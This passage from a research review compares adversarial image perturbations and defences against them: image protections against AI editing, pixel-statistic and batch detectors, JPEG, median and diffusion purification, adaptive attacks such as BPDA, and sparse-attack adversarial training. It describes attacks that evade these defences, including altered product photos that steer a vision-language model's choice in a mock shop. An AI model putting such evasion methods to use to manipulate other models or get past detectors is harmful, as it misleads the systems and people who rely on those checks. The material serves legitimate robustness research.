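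*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), the newest test, provides evidence that some of the protective effect survived processing. In its longer sequences, which mix ordinary processing with AI edits, protected pictures drifted further from the original than unprotected pictures put through the same steps. The study also applied JPEG, blur, cropping and similar changes to pictures protected at 12/255, and concludes that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat protection. This part is weaker evidence because it compares the processed picture with the original, with no AI edit afterwards. AdvDM's similarity score was 0.872 before JPEG and 0.874 after it, which shows that the picture remained slightly altered, but not that it would still disrupt an editor.

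### Frequency or amount?

Budget use and frequency are separate properties. Suppose the change in one row of pixels alternates between +16 and −16, while every pixel in a second row changes by +16. Both rows have a u of 1. A mild blur that gives each pixel half its own change and a quarter of each neighbour's reduces the first pattern to zero and leaves the second unchanged, except at the ends of the rows.

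Kim and colleagues argue that the protections they tested are so easy to remove because they add too much energy at high frequencies, where natural pictures have little. This can be true even of AdvDM, whose visible pattern is low-frequency, because even a small amount of fine noise stands out where the picture has so little energy. Their own method, BlurGuard, blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region of the picture to keep the protected picture's spectrum close to the original's.

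They tested it at 16/255 against seven purifiers, keeping the worst result for each picture. Their main measure was FID, which compares two sets of pictures using a network's features. Here a higher FID means protection changed the edits more.

| Method | FID, unpurified | FID, worst case after purification | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202.0 | 92.2 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38% |
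| Mist | 233.7 | 91.0 | 39% |
| SDS | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116.2 | 107.9 | 93% |

The 93% flatters BlurGuard, which had by far the weakest effect before purification. Its lead over AdvDM afterwards is about 10%.

A more direct comparison adds the learned blur to PhotoGuard's objective without the rule about matching the spectrum. The worst-case FID rose from 92 to 114 at the same ε. The blurred version also stopped taking the sign of the gradient, so blur may not explain the whole increase. We can't check how much of the budget each version used, because the paper's PSNR figures don't fit its budgets. For example, it reports 32.0 dB at 4/255, where even full saturation would give 36.1 dB.

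Zhao and colleagues' results also support the frequency explanation, at least for JPEG. At both budgets, JPEG helped the editor least against AdvDM and SDS, two of the methods that Hong and colleagues describe as low-frequency. These two also protected best in a test of style imitation at 8/255, where a model trained on JPEG-compressed pictures reproduced the artist's style in about 65% of its outputs, compared with over 90% for PhotoGuard and Mist. In Hong and colleagues' PSNR figures, AdvDM and SDS used slightly less of the budget than PhotoGuard, so larger perturbations are unlikely to explain the difference.

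Other results don't fit. DIA-PT also leaves a low-frequency pattern, but JPEG compression removed most of its effect. AdverseCleaner, which should spare broad patterns, weakened AdvDM more than it weakened PhotoGuard. Giving each method a single label is probably too crude, since the visible part of a perturbation may not be the part that disrupts the model.

For a given method, the size of the perturbation still matters. When Kim and colleagues cut the budget of the blurred version from 16/255 to 4/255, its worst-case FID fell almost proportionally, from 114 to 29. So frequency content explains the differences between methods at one budget better than budget use does, though mainly for compression. Within any one method, ε largely determines how much of the protection survives processing. Separating these two influences properly would require holding the mean squared change fixed, varying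 only the blur, and measuring the edits after each kind of processing.

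## Detectors, filters and purification: which pattern each one catches

Spatial frequency affects how easily software can spot a perturbation, as well as how well the perturbation survives processing. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a detector that needs only the image, with no access to the classifier and no examples of attacks. It computes

T = gradient energy / sum of squared pixel values

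Here the gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient of a model's loss. Its energy, T, is the sum of its squares over the image. Photographs tend to have large changes mainly at the edges of objects, so T is small. A perturbation that changes sign from one pixel to the next adds brightness changes across the whole image and raises T. The detector flags any image whose T exceeds a threshold.

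Corbino attacked SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, on one photograph of peppers with a budget of 16/255. FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on how the detector estimated the gradient. PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times its clean value. A smooth wave with the same peak of 16 levels left T within 1% of its clean value.

The wave isn't a perfect control, because it matches FGSM's largest change but has a u of only 1/4. A taller wave would make little difference, though, because adding a pattern smoother than the photograph shouldn't raise T much, however large the pattern is. The wave alone has a T of about 0.006, compared with 0.023 for the clean photograph and about 4 for independent noise of ±16.

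Amplitude still matters for fine patterns, because the gradient energy they add grows with the square of their amplitude. By that rule, FGSM would raise T to about 1.8 to 2.0 times its clean value at 8/255, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times at 4/255. Corbino didn't test sparse attacks, but an isolated pixel differs from its neighbours as sharply as noise does, so the same rule should roughly apply. BruSLe's 50 replaced pixels have about the same mean squared change as FGSM at 4/255, so they would raise T by a similar amount. GreedyPixel's black-box ImageNet examples would raise it by about 1%.

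Corbino attributes PGD's lower score to the budget it leaves unused, which fits the numbers fairly well. PGD added about 30% as much gradient energy as FGSM, and it had a u of 0.39 at the same budget in the benchmark of 23 transfer attacks.

One photograph can't show how well the detector works. A clean picture of gravel or foliage could easily have twice the T of the peppers, which would put it level with the PGD example. Corbino explains how to set the threshold from clean images but reports no false-positive rate. Corbino also concedes that an attacker who minimises T while keeping the error could bring T close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger budget.

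### Testing a batch of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for attacks using the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. The test compares a batch of images with a set of known clean ones. It measures how widely the features spread across the batch and how each image's features vary when the test adds random noise. The threshold allows false alarms on about 5% of clean batches.

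The table gives detection rates for batches of 50 images that had all fooled the classifier.

| Images | Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | 74.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 21.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
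| ImageNet | FGSM | 13.5% | 31.2% | 62.0% | 96.6% |

FGSM was the easier attack for Corbino's detector to detect, but at budgets from 2/255 to 4/255 it was the hardest of these three attacks for USAD to detect. A heavily saturated perturbation can be easy to see in the pixels and still change the features less than a better-aimed one.

USAD also caught every batch from Sparse-PGD, an attack that limits the number of changed pixels, at 10 (about 1% of the image), 20, 50 and 100 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. This makes sense because USAD tests features, which a sparse attack also has to change. But Sparse-PGD doesn't cap the size of each change, so the result doesn't apply to sparse perturbations with a small ε. Against small L1 perturbations, from L1-APGD with a norm of 10, the spread measure alone caught 97.7% of batches and the noise measure, the other part of the test, only 23.1%.

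Zhou and colleagues also tried an L-infinity attack at 4/255 that minimised the detector's score while fooling the classifier. In batches of 10, detection fell from 100% to 81.8%, but in batches of 20 it was still 99.8%. Mixing in clean images reduced detection more. When only 10 of 50 images came from ordinary PGD at 4/255, USAD flagged 35% of batches. A test like this is unlikely to catch an attacker who sends one altered image among many normal ones.

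### Rounding and median filters

Filters try to remove the perturbation instead of reporting it. *Feature Squeezing* tested two simple ones, which suit opposite patterns.

Reducing the bit depth rounds each coordinate to the nearest of a smaller set of values. With 4 bits, there are 16 values, spaced 17 levels apart. Values of 100 and 104 both become 102, so a change of 4 levels disappears. A change from 100 to 228 becomes a change from 102 to 221, which is nearly as large.

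A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If eight pixels have a value of 100 and an attacker sets the ninth to 255, the median is still 100, so the change vanishes. A solid block of changed pixels can survive because changed values can outnumber unchanged ones in a pixel's neighbourhood.

Both filters are somewhat less selective on real photographs. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 4 levels crosses a rounding cutoff at 4 of every 17 coordinates, and rounding enlarges it to 17 levels there. The average change is still 4 levels, so rounding would preserve the attack on average against a linear model. Rounding is much more reliable on MNIST, where most pixels are far from the cutoff between black and white.

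The median filter does more against dense patterns than the example suggests. On a flat patch with random changes of ±8, the median of nine pixels is still off by 8 levels, but in the direction that most of the nine pixels changed. That direction matches the center pixel's original change only 64% of the time, which would cut the effect on a linear model to about 27% of its original size.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy after filtering. The MNIST tests used 1 bit and a 3 by 3 median window, and the others used 4 bits and a 2 by 2 window. Each attack covered 100 images.

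| Images | Attack | No filter | Bit depth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterated sign | 9% | 87% | 14% |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated sign | 8% | 29% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 69% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0% | 7% | 88% |
| ImageNet | Iterated sign | 0% | 4% | 28% |
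| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 66% | 75% |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0% | 38% | 85% |

On MNIST, as expected, rounding worked better against dense changes and the median filter against sparse ones. On colour images, the median filter worked better against both, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images more. Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.8% to 89.3% with the median filter and to 93.1% with rounding.

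The iterated sign attack survived filtering best on the colour images. The size of its changes doesn't explain this, because its largest change on CIFAR-10 was about 2 levels, compared with 3 for Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack. The attacks' different goals may explain it, since an attack that aims for a chosen label could leave the correct label a close second.

*Feature Squeezing* uses the filters mainly as a detector. It runs the classifier on the original and filtered images, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and flags the image if the total is too large. With several filters combined and a false-positive rate of about 5%, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of examples from the L0 attack but only 55% from the iterated sign attack and 21% from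 FGSM. Corbino's detector should show nearly the reverse pattern.

These attacks all ignored the filters. *Feature Squeezing* itself describes a simple way around a 1-bit filter used alone. The attacker makes every pixel almost mid-grey, slightly above or below the cutoff, and the filter turns the grey image into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. (The combined detector would easily catch that trick.)

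### JPEG compression

JPEG splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern instead of rounding pixel values. At quality 50, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 10 to 121, and finer patterns mostly get larger steps. Fine patterns are weak in most photographs, so their strengths round to zero, and they usually still do after a small perturbation is added.

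JPEG should remove sparse perturbations well if ε is small and less well if the changes are large. Independent changes of ±8 levels at every pixel give each wave pattern in an 8×8 JPEG block a typical strength of 8, and JPEG erases much of that. Changing only one pixel in the block by 8 levels gives a typical strength of 1, but changing it by 128 levels gives 16, so more of the perturbation survives.

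Early results with JPEG compression were weak. *Feature Squeezing* cites a test in which JPEG at quality 10 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples at 16/255. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ran several attacks at 8/255 on each of 126 photographs containing text and counted the worst result for each photograph. The attackers didn't know the defence, but some designed their perturbations to survive a range of JPEG qualities.

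| JPEG quality | Accuracy, preparation for qualities 60 to 95 | Accuracy after adding an attack prepared for 10 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.9% | 57.1% |
| 30 | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| 50 | 47.9% | 47.1% |

Without JPEG, accuracy under the full set of attacks was 22.8%. Compression clearly helped, but part of its benefit at low quality arose because attackers hadn't expected such strong compression.

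### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification hides the perturbation under random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The best-known method, DiffPure, first computes

noisy image = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · noise

where a smaller a means more noise. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 runs 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps. With a standard schedule, a is then about 0.90, and the noise has a typical size of about 43 levels relative to the picture.

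A change of 8 levels is a fifth of the typical noise, so the denoiser should remove fine ±8 grain along with everything else that resembles noise. A mid-grey pixel turned black or white moves by about three times the typical noise in all three channels at once. Noise alone would produce a pixel this extreme in about one CIFAR-10 image in a hundred, so the denoiser should treat it as part of the picture. An isolated change of 8 levels should disappear as easily as a dense one. The size of each change relative to the noise therefore matters more here than sparsity.

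Smooth dense patterns are easier to detect. If a perturbation brightens a 20 by 20 area by 8 levels, averaging over its 400 pixels shrinks the noise to about 2 levels, so the 8-level shift is clear. Lin and colleagues found that a median of 91% of the energy of low-frequency perturbations remained in the attacked photo after one purifier had processed it, though the model usually still gave the right answer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation, which weakens its effect.

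Purification fails most clearly on adversarial patches, which are solid blocks of large changes. *DIFFender* (2023) reports that DiffPure left the patch in place when the noise ran for 15% or 50% of the full schedule, and lost the structure of the whole image at 70% or 90%. *DIFFender* locates the patch by finding the region that denoising fails to remove, then restores only that area.

Scattered pixels are a less extreme case. Wang and colleagues found that, against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack succeeded on 21.5% of images and BruSLe succeeded on 30.8%. The noise argument predicts a gap in this direction.

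### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attacker who knows about a filter can include it when computing the attack. Filters that round values have no useful gradient, so the attacker applies the filter but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This is called BPDA. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker also averages the gradient over several runs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA works fairly well against JPEG and blurring, whose output stays close to the input, and much worse against diffusion purifiers.

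Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks on classifiers that got around bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They ran their own test in a mock web shop where Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose one of five products. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a clearly visible amount, to make the model choose it. The table gives the share of correct choices on 60 pages. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) is a purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest.

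| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification, same noise everywhere | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| *Divide and Conquer* | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| *Divide and Conquer*, more noise outside the attended area | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The adaptive attack removed most of JPEG's protection but left the purifiers with much of theirs. The purifiers' real robustness could be lower, because gradients through a random denoiser are hard to estimate, so a better attack might succeed more often.

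*ADBM* (2024) compares evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy against BPDA and 71.3% against its creators' own adaptive attack. An attack using the full gradient, 200 steps and an average over 20 runs per step reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and more steps or runs did not reduce it further.

An attacker who also knows the random numbers can lower accuracy further. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, cite tests in which DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%, or 5.0% with a denoiser that adds no randomness. Their alternative fixes its random numbers in advance and searches near the input for an image that a diffusion-type model reconstructs well. It kept 67.9% accuracy against L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and 66.9% against L1 attacks with a total of 12. These two figures are probably too high, because Hoang and colleagues relied on BPDA, the shortcut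 that made DiffPure look about 36 points stronger than it was.

*ADBM* offers a better comparison of dense and concentrated changes, because it uses the stronger attack for all three norms.

| Purifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

DiffPure did about equally well against the L-infinity and L1 attacks, with a gap no larger than the variation between runs. Large changes to a few coordinates therefore gave no clear advantage here, despite the noise argument. The test isn't conclusive because the budgets are not matched in difficulty and an L1 attack can spread its changes over more coordinates than an L0 attack can. ADBM, which retrains DiffPure's diffusion model on L-infinity perturbations, improved accuracy by 5.5 points against L-infinity attacks and by 5.3 points against L1 attacks, which weren't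 in its training.

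## Adversarial training: protection against one pattern and not another

Purification changes the image before it reaches the model. Adversarial training changes the model instead, by training it on perturbed images with their correct labels. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the goal as

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of (the maximum over permitted δ of the loss at x + δ)

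where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD usually solves approximately for each batch of images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that PGD produces.

### What training on the cube covers

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits every perturbation in the cube, including (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0) as well as the corners. PGD mostly produces heavily saturated examples, so training may never include a sparse one. In principle this doesn't matter, because if the worst perturbation in the cube doesn't change the label, no sparse perturbation in the cube does either. But training only gives this protection if its attack finds something close to the worst case. For example, the networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on FGSM examples ended with zero accuracy under PGD.

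An attack with no limit on the size of its changes leaves the cube once it changes any coordinate by more than the training limit. Turning a mid-grey pixel black changes three coordinates by about 128 levels each, 16 times that limit, and the training objective does not reward the model for resisting changes that large.

Gradients may explain why the protection might not extend to other patterns. An L-infinity perturbation of small size ε, such as FGSM's, can raise the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, so training against such perturbations should reduce that norm. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) confirms this reduction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and finds that larger training budgets leave more gradient entries close to zero.

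Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an undefended model has a gradient of 0.01 at all 3,072 coordinates, and that training leaves 0.0075 at 512 of them and zero elsewhere. The most that a saturated perturbation at 8/255 can add to the loss falls from 0.96 to 0.12. An attacker who moves the 60 best coordinates by half the pixel range could add 0.30 before training and still add 0.225 afterwards. (This is only a rough guide, because the linear approximation is poor for changes that large.)

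### GreedyPixel against trained networks

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on three CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained on L-infinity perturbations, on the purifier DiffPure and on a detector. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the share of examples the detector flagged. DeCoWA is a transfer attack, MCG uses a generator, and SQBA combines surrogate gradients with queries.

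| Attack | Limit | No defence | WideResNet-28 | WideResNet-82 | XCiT | DiffPure | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 4/255 | 100% | 16.0% | 13.1% | 20.7% | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 100% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4/255 | 100% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 21.4% | 25.4% | 8.4% |
| DeCoWA | 4/255 | 8.7% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 13.4% | 16.2% | 7.7% |
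| MCG | 4/255 | 99.5% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| SQBA | 4/255 | 13.0% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 15.1% | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | 4/255 | 100% | 16.4% | 14.0% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| BruSLe | none | 98.7% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 57.1% | 30.8% | 81.9% |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | none | 100% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 36.2% | 31.5% |

At 4/255, adversarial training cut the success rates of AutoAttack and GreedyPixel from 100% to between 14% and 22%, and the two attacks' rates never differed by more than 0.5 points. Any wrong label counts as a success, so some of the remaining successes may be images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Zhong and Liu report 92.4% accuracy on clean images for what appears to be the same WideResNet-28, so such images could account for up to 7.6 points of AutoAttack's 16.7% success rate.

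The match between the two attacks is weak evidence about sparsity. GreedyPixel didn't stop at the first error here and had enough queries to visit every pixel twice. It leaves a pixel unchanged only if none of the eight colour combinations lowers the margin, which should be uncommon. The final perturbations were probably dense, so the comparison is between two ways of reaching a corner of the cube.

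Stopping early would have shown how many pixels GreedyPixel needed for each success. It would not have changed the attack's success rates on the trained networks, because GreedyPixel never accepts a change that raises the margin. A sparse attack at 4/255 can't break more images than the best possible dense attack at 4/255, but the table doesn't show how many fewer it would break if it were limited to, say, 100 pixels.

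Without the size limit, BruSLe fooled the trained networks on 57% to 76% of images by changing at most 10 pixels. GreedyPixel, which had no cap on the number of pixels it could change, fooled them on all but 7% to 17%. Those failures reflect the limits of its search rather than the strength of the networks, because an attacker who can replace every pixel could submit a photograph of something else.

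The detector was trained on examples from seven attacks, including adversarial patches, and its threshold flags 5% of clean images. It caught few examples from the attacks limited to 4/255, but most of BruSLe's. If detection were independent of whether an example fools the classifier, 13% of BruSLe's examples would both fool the WideResNet-28 and escape detection, compared with 15% for AutoAttack and 58% for unlimited GreedyPixel. Adding this detector to an adversarially trained network could therefore largely make up for its weakness to BruSLe, but not its weakness to GreedyPixel.

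DiffPure's pattern of protection was nearly the opposite of adversarial training's. It was somewhat weaker than training against most of the limited attacks and much stronger against the unlimited ones. Part of each DiffPure figure is damage from the purifier itself, since DeCoWA succeeded almost twice as often with purification as without it. DiffPure's measured advantage over training is also probably too large, because attacks do much better when they take DiffPure into account.

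### Training on sparse perturbations

The direct remedy is to train on sparse attacks, which requires one that works in a few steps. Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as a mask times a set of changes, as SAIF does, but updates both differently:

1. Update the changes with sign steps, as in PGD, limited only by the valid pixel range.
2. Update a continuous score for each pixel by following the gradient.
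3. Put the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask and leave out the rest.
4. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, draw new random scores.

One version of the attack updates the changes only at pixels currently in the mask, while another updates them at all pixels so that a pixel already has a useful value when it enters the mask. Zhong and Liu combine both versions with Sparse-RS, a black-box attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help. The resulting ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

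The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks when each attack may change 20 pixels by any amount. PGD₀ is Croce and Hein's sparse version of PGD. TRADES trains networks to balance accuracy on clean images against stable predictions on perturbed ones.

| Training | Clean images | PGD₀ | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
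| L-infinity, 8/255 (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 21.4–29.3% | 9.0–9.9% | 6.1–8.5% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, 0.5 (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 17.2–31.8% | 5.8–15.8% | 10.5–18.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, 12 (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 37.1–39.8% | 17.9–18.1% | 24.6–25.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
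| Sparse-PGD with TRADES (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

L-infinity training gave very little protection here. L1 training did better, which makes sense because L1 attacks also make large changes to a few coordinates. Training on Sparse-PGD did much better still. That training used 20 attack steps per batch and a larger limit of 120 pixels.

Even that protection depends on how the pixels are arranged. The sTRADES network kept 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels but only 26.7% against a 5 by 5 patch (25 pixels). A network trained on patches of that size kept 55.9% against the same kind of patch. Against two 3 by 3 patches (18 pixels in total), the sTRADES network kept 46.7% and the patch-trained network kept 72.3%.

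Zhong and Liu also ran a sparse attack inside the cube, though only on an undefended network. They confined the changes to a movable letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, about 3.5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. At 8/255, this cut accuracy from 83.0% to 2.0%, with a PSNR of at least 44.7 dB. With a circle of 208 pixels, accuracy fell only to 44.2% at 8/255 and to 8.8% at 64/255. Running the same test on an L-infinity-trained network would answer the question that GreedyPixel's table leaves open.

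### Why one-step training fails

Running twenty attack steps per batch requires a lot of computation. When Zhong and colleagues tried one step instead, the accuracy of sAT under the ensemble fell from 36.2% to zero.

The network had overfitted to the one-step attack, much as networks can overfit to FGSM, but for a different reason. With FGSM, the problem is the size of the changes, and a smaller step in the same direction may still fool the network. Here the attack changed the wrong pixels, and changing them by a different amount didn't help. When Zhong and colleagues scaled down their one-step perturbations, they found no size at which accuracy collapsed. One network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images, 90.4% of images with the full one-step perturbation, and at least 69.1% at any size in between.

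The training loss for sparse perturbations is also unusually jagged. A tiny change in the model's parameters can make an entirely different set of pixels the most damaging, so the training images change abruptly. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the training gradient can jump, which grows with the distance between the worst perturbations before and after the change. At the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, two L-infinity perturbations can be at most about 3.5 apart in L2 distance, while two sparse perturbations that each change 360 coordinates, with none in common, can be almost 27 apart.

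They smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace "certainly a cat" with a spread of probabilities, for example an average of the network's earlier predictions. A trade-off loss mixes clean and perturbed images:

(1 − α) × clean loss + α × adversarial loss

A smaller α reduces the possible jumps but also gives robustness less weight. TRADES combines both ideas. These are the results of one-step training, measured with the ensemble at 20 pixels.

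| One-step training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from earlier predictions | 29.3% |
| TRADES | 31.0% |
| TRADES, with its loss also guiding the attack | 55.4% |
| TRADES and soft labels from earlier predictions | 61.4% |
| The same, with random noise added to training images | 63.0% |

Soft labels did the most to prevent overfitting, since the trade-off loss alone still led to it. The best one-step version took 50 minutes to train. A 20-step version with the same additions took over five hours and reached 65.5%. The one-step version was 1.3 points more accurate than plain 20-step sTRADES under attack, but 7.3 points less accurate on clean images.

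### Training against several norms

A model can also train on several kinds of perturbation at once. The simplest method makes one adversarial example per norm and averages the losses. *Generalist++* (2025) lists newer alternatives called MSD, E-AT and RAMP.

The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right under every attack. As *S2O* (2026) points out, it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. *Generalist++* instead defines its union score as the average of the L-infinity and L2 results, so a model with 50% and 70% would score 60%, although its true union accuracy could be at most 50%.

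The choice of budgets matters as much as the number of norms. *S2O* tests two combinations of budgets, one of which is 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving every coordinate by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of only 0.43, so the whole L-infinity cube fits inside the L2 budget. With perfect attacks, the L-infinity test would add nothing to the L2 test. The other combination avoids this problem by using 8/255 for L-infinity and 1.5 for L2, since the corners of that cube have an L2 norm of 1.74 and fall outside the L2 budget.

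Neither combination covers the sparse attacks above. Turning 20 mid-grey pixels black or white gives an L1 norm of 30 and an L2 norm of 3.9, well above every budget in the test. A model could therefore have a good union score and still be easy to fool by changing 20 pixels.

Training for more kinds of attack also tends to lower accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports lower robust accuracy when training and testing use L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. Training against even one norm can greatly reduce accuracy. The two L1-trained networks above have clean accuracy 13 to 18 points below the undefended network's. But the L-infinity network with 92.4% lost only 1.5 points, so the loss also depends heavily on the architecture and training data.

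### How weak attacks overstate robustness

In the Sparse-PGD table, the network trained on PGD₀ kept 56.0% accuracy against PGD₀ but 2.4% against the ensemble. Networks trained on Sparse-PGD also lose accuracy against other attacks, though less. One of them, sAT, kept 75.3% against the better version of Sparse-PGD but 36.2% against Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) traces this to how the attacks accept changes. Sparse-PGD keeps every step, even if it doesn't help. On sAT and sTRADES, the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to be the less useful ones, so the attack kept moving to poor sets of pixels. Sparse-RS keeps only improvements, so a bad proposal wastes only one query.

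The study calculates how many steps an attack would need on a 1,024-pixel image if the attacker can change 20 pixels and must include 10 of the 50 that would help. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random but keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

Its own attack, GRS, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what colour to give them, then keeps the swap only if the loss shows that it helped. In the study's tests, which put no limit on the size of each change, removing that last rule raises the accuracy of sTRADES under attack from 58.0% to 87.2%.

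| Networks | Pixels | Better Sparse-PGD version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (5) | 20 | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% | 48.2–60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (4) | 20 | 5.8–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% | 58.0–69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 73.5% |
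| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity (4) | 50 | 5.3–30.5% | 6.5–40.3% | 4.2–28.4% | 4.0–26.4% | 19.0–58.6% |

L-infinity training helps a little outside the cube, at least on CIFAR-10. When the ensemble could change 5 pixels, it left the undefended network with 5.7% accuracy and one L-infinity-trained network with 44.3%. At 20 pixels, most of that advantage was gone. On ImageNet, L-infinity training made little difference. With 20 pixels, GRS left an undefended ResNet-50 with 17.2% accuracy and two L-infinity-trained ones with 20.3% and 16.9%.

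GreedyPixel is a weak attack when it may change only a few pixels. It ranks the pixels only once, on the clean image. Testing sTRADES with GreedyPixel alone would give an accuracy of 83.3%, but the true figure is at most 55.3%, the result of a longer run of an earlier version of GRS.

An attack that leaves budget unused can mislead in the same way. The full-budget sign attack fools the linear classifier from the worked example, but an attack that moved every coordinate half as far (u = 0.25) would fail, making the classifier look robust at 8/255. The 40-step PGD with steps of ε/40 is a realistic example of an attack that underuses the budget, because few of its coordinates reach the limit.

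Measuring u on the images where an attack failed would expose this problem. A low value means the attack left part of the budget unused. A high value is weaker evidence, because random noise of ±ε also has a u of 1. To catch more of the remaining problems, researchers could compare attacks that search differently, run them for longer, and raise the budget until they should succeed every time. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, as in the one-step networks, is an especially clear warning.

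Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, suggest also estimating how common successful perturbations are, because a defence that removed 99% of them around every image would still have zero accuracy against a perfect attack. For L-infinity budgets, their method picks a random corner of the cube and lets PGD change a growing number of randomly chosen coordinates until it succeeds. The more coordinates PGD needs, the rarer successful perturbations are. However, if successful corners were scattered evenly, removing 99% of them would raise the count by only about 7 coordinates out of 3,072.

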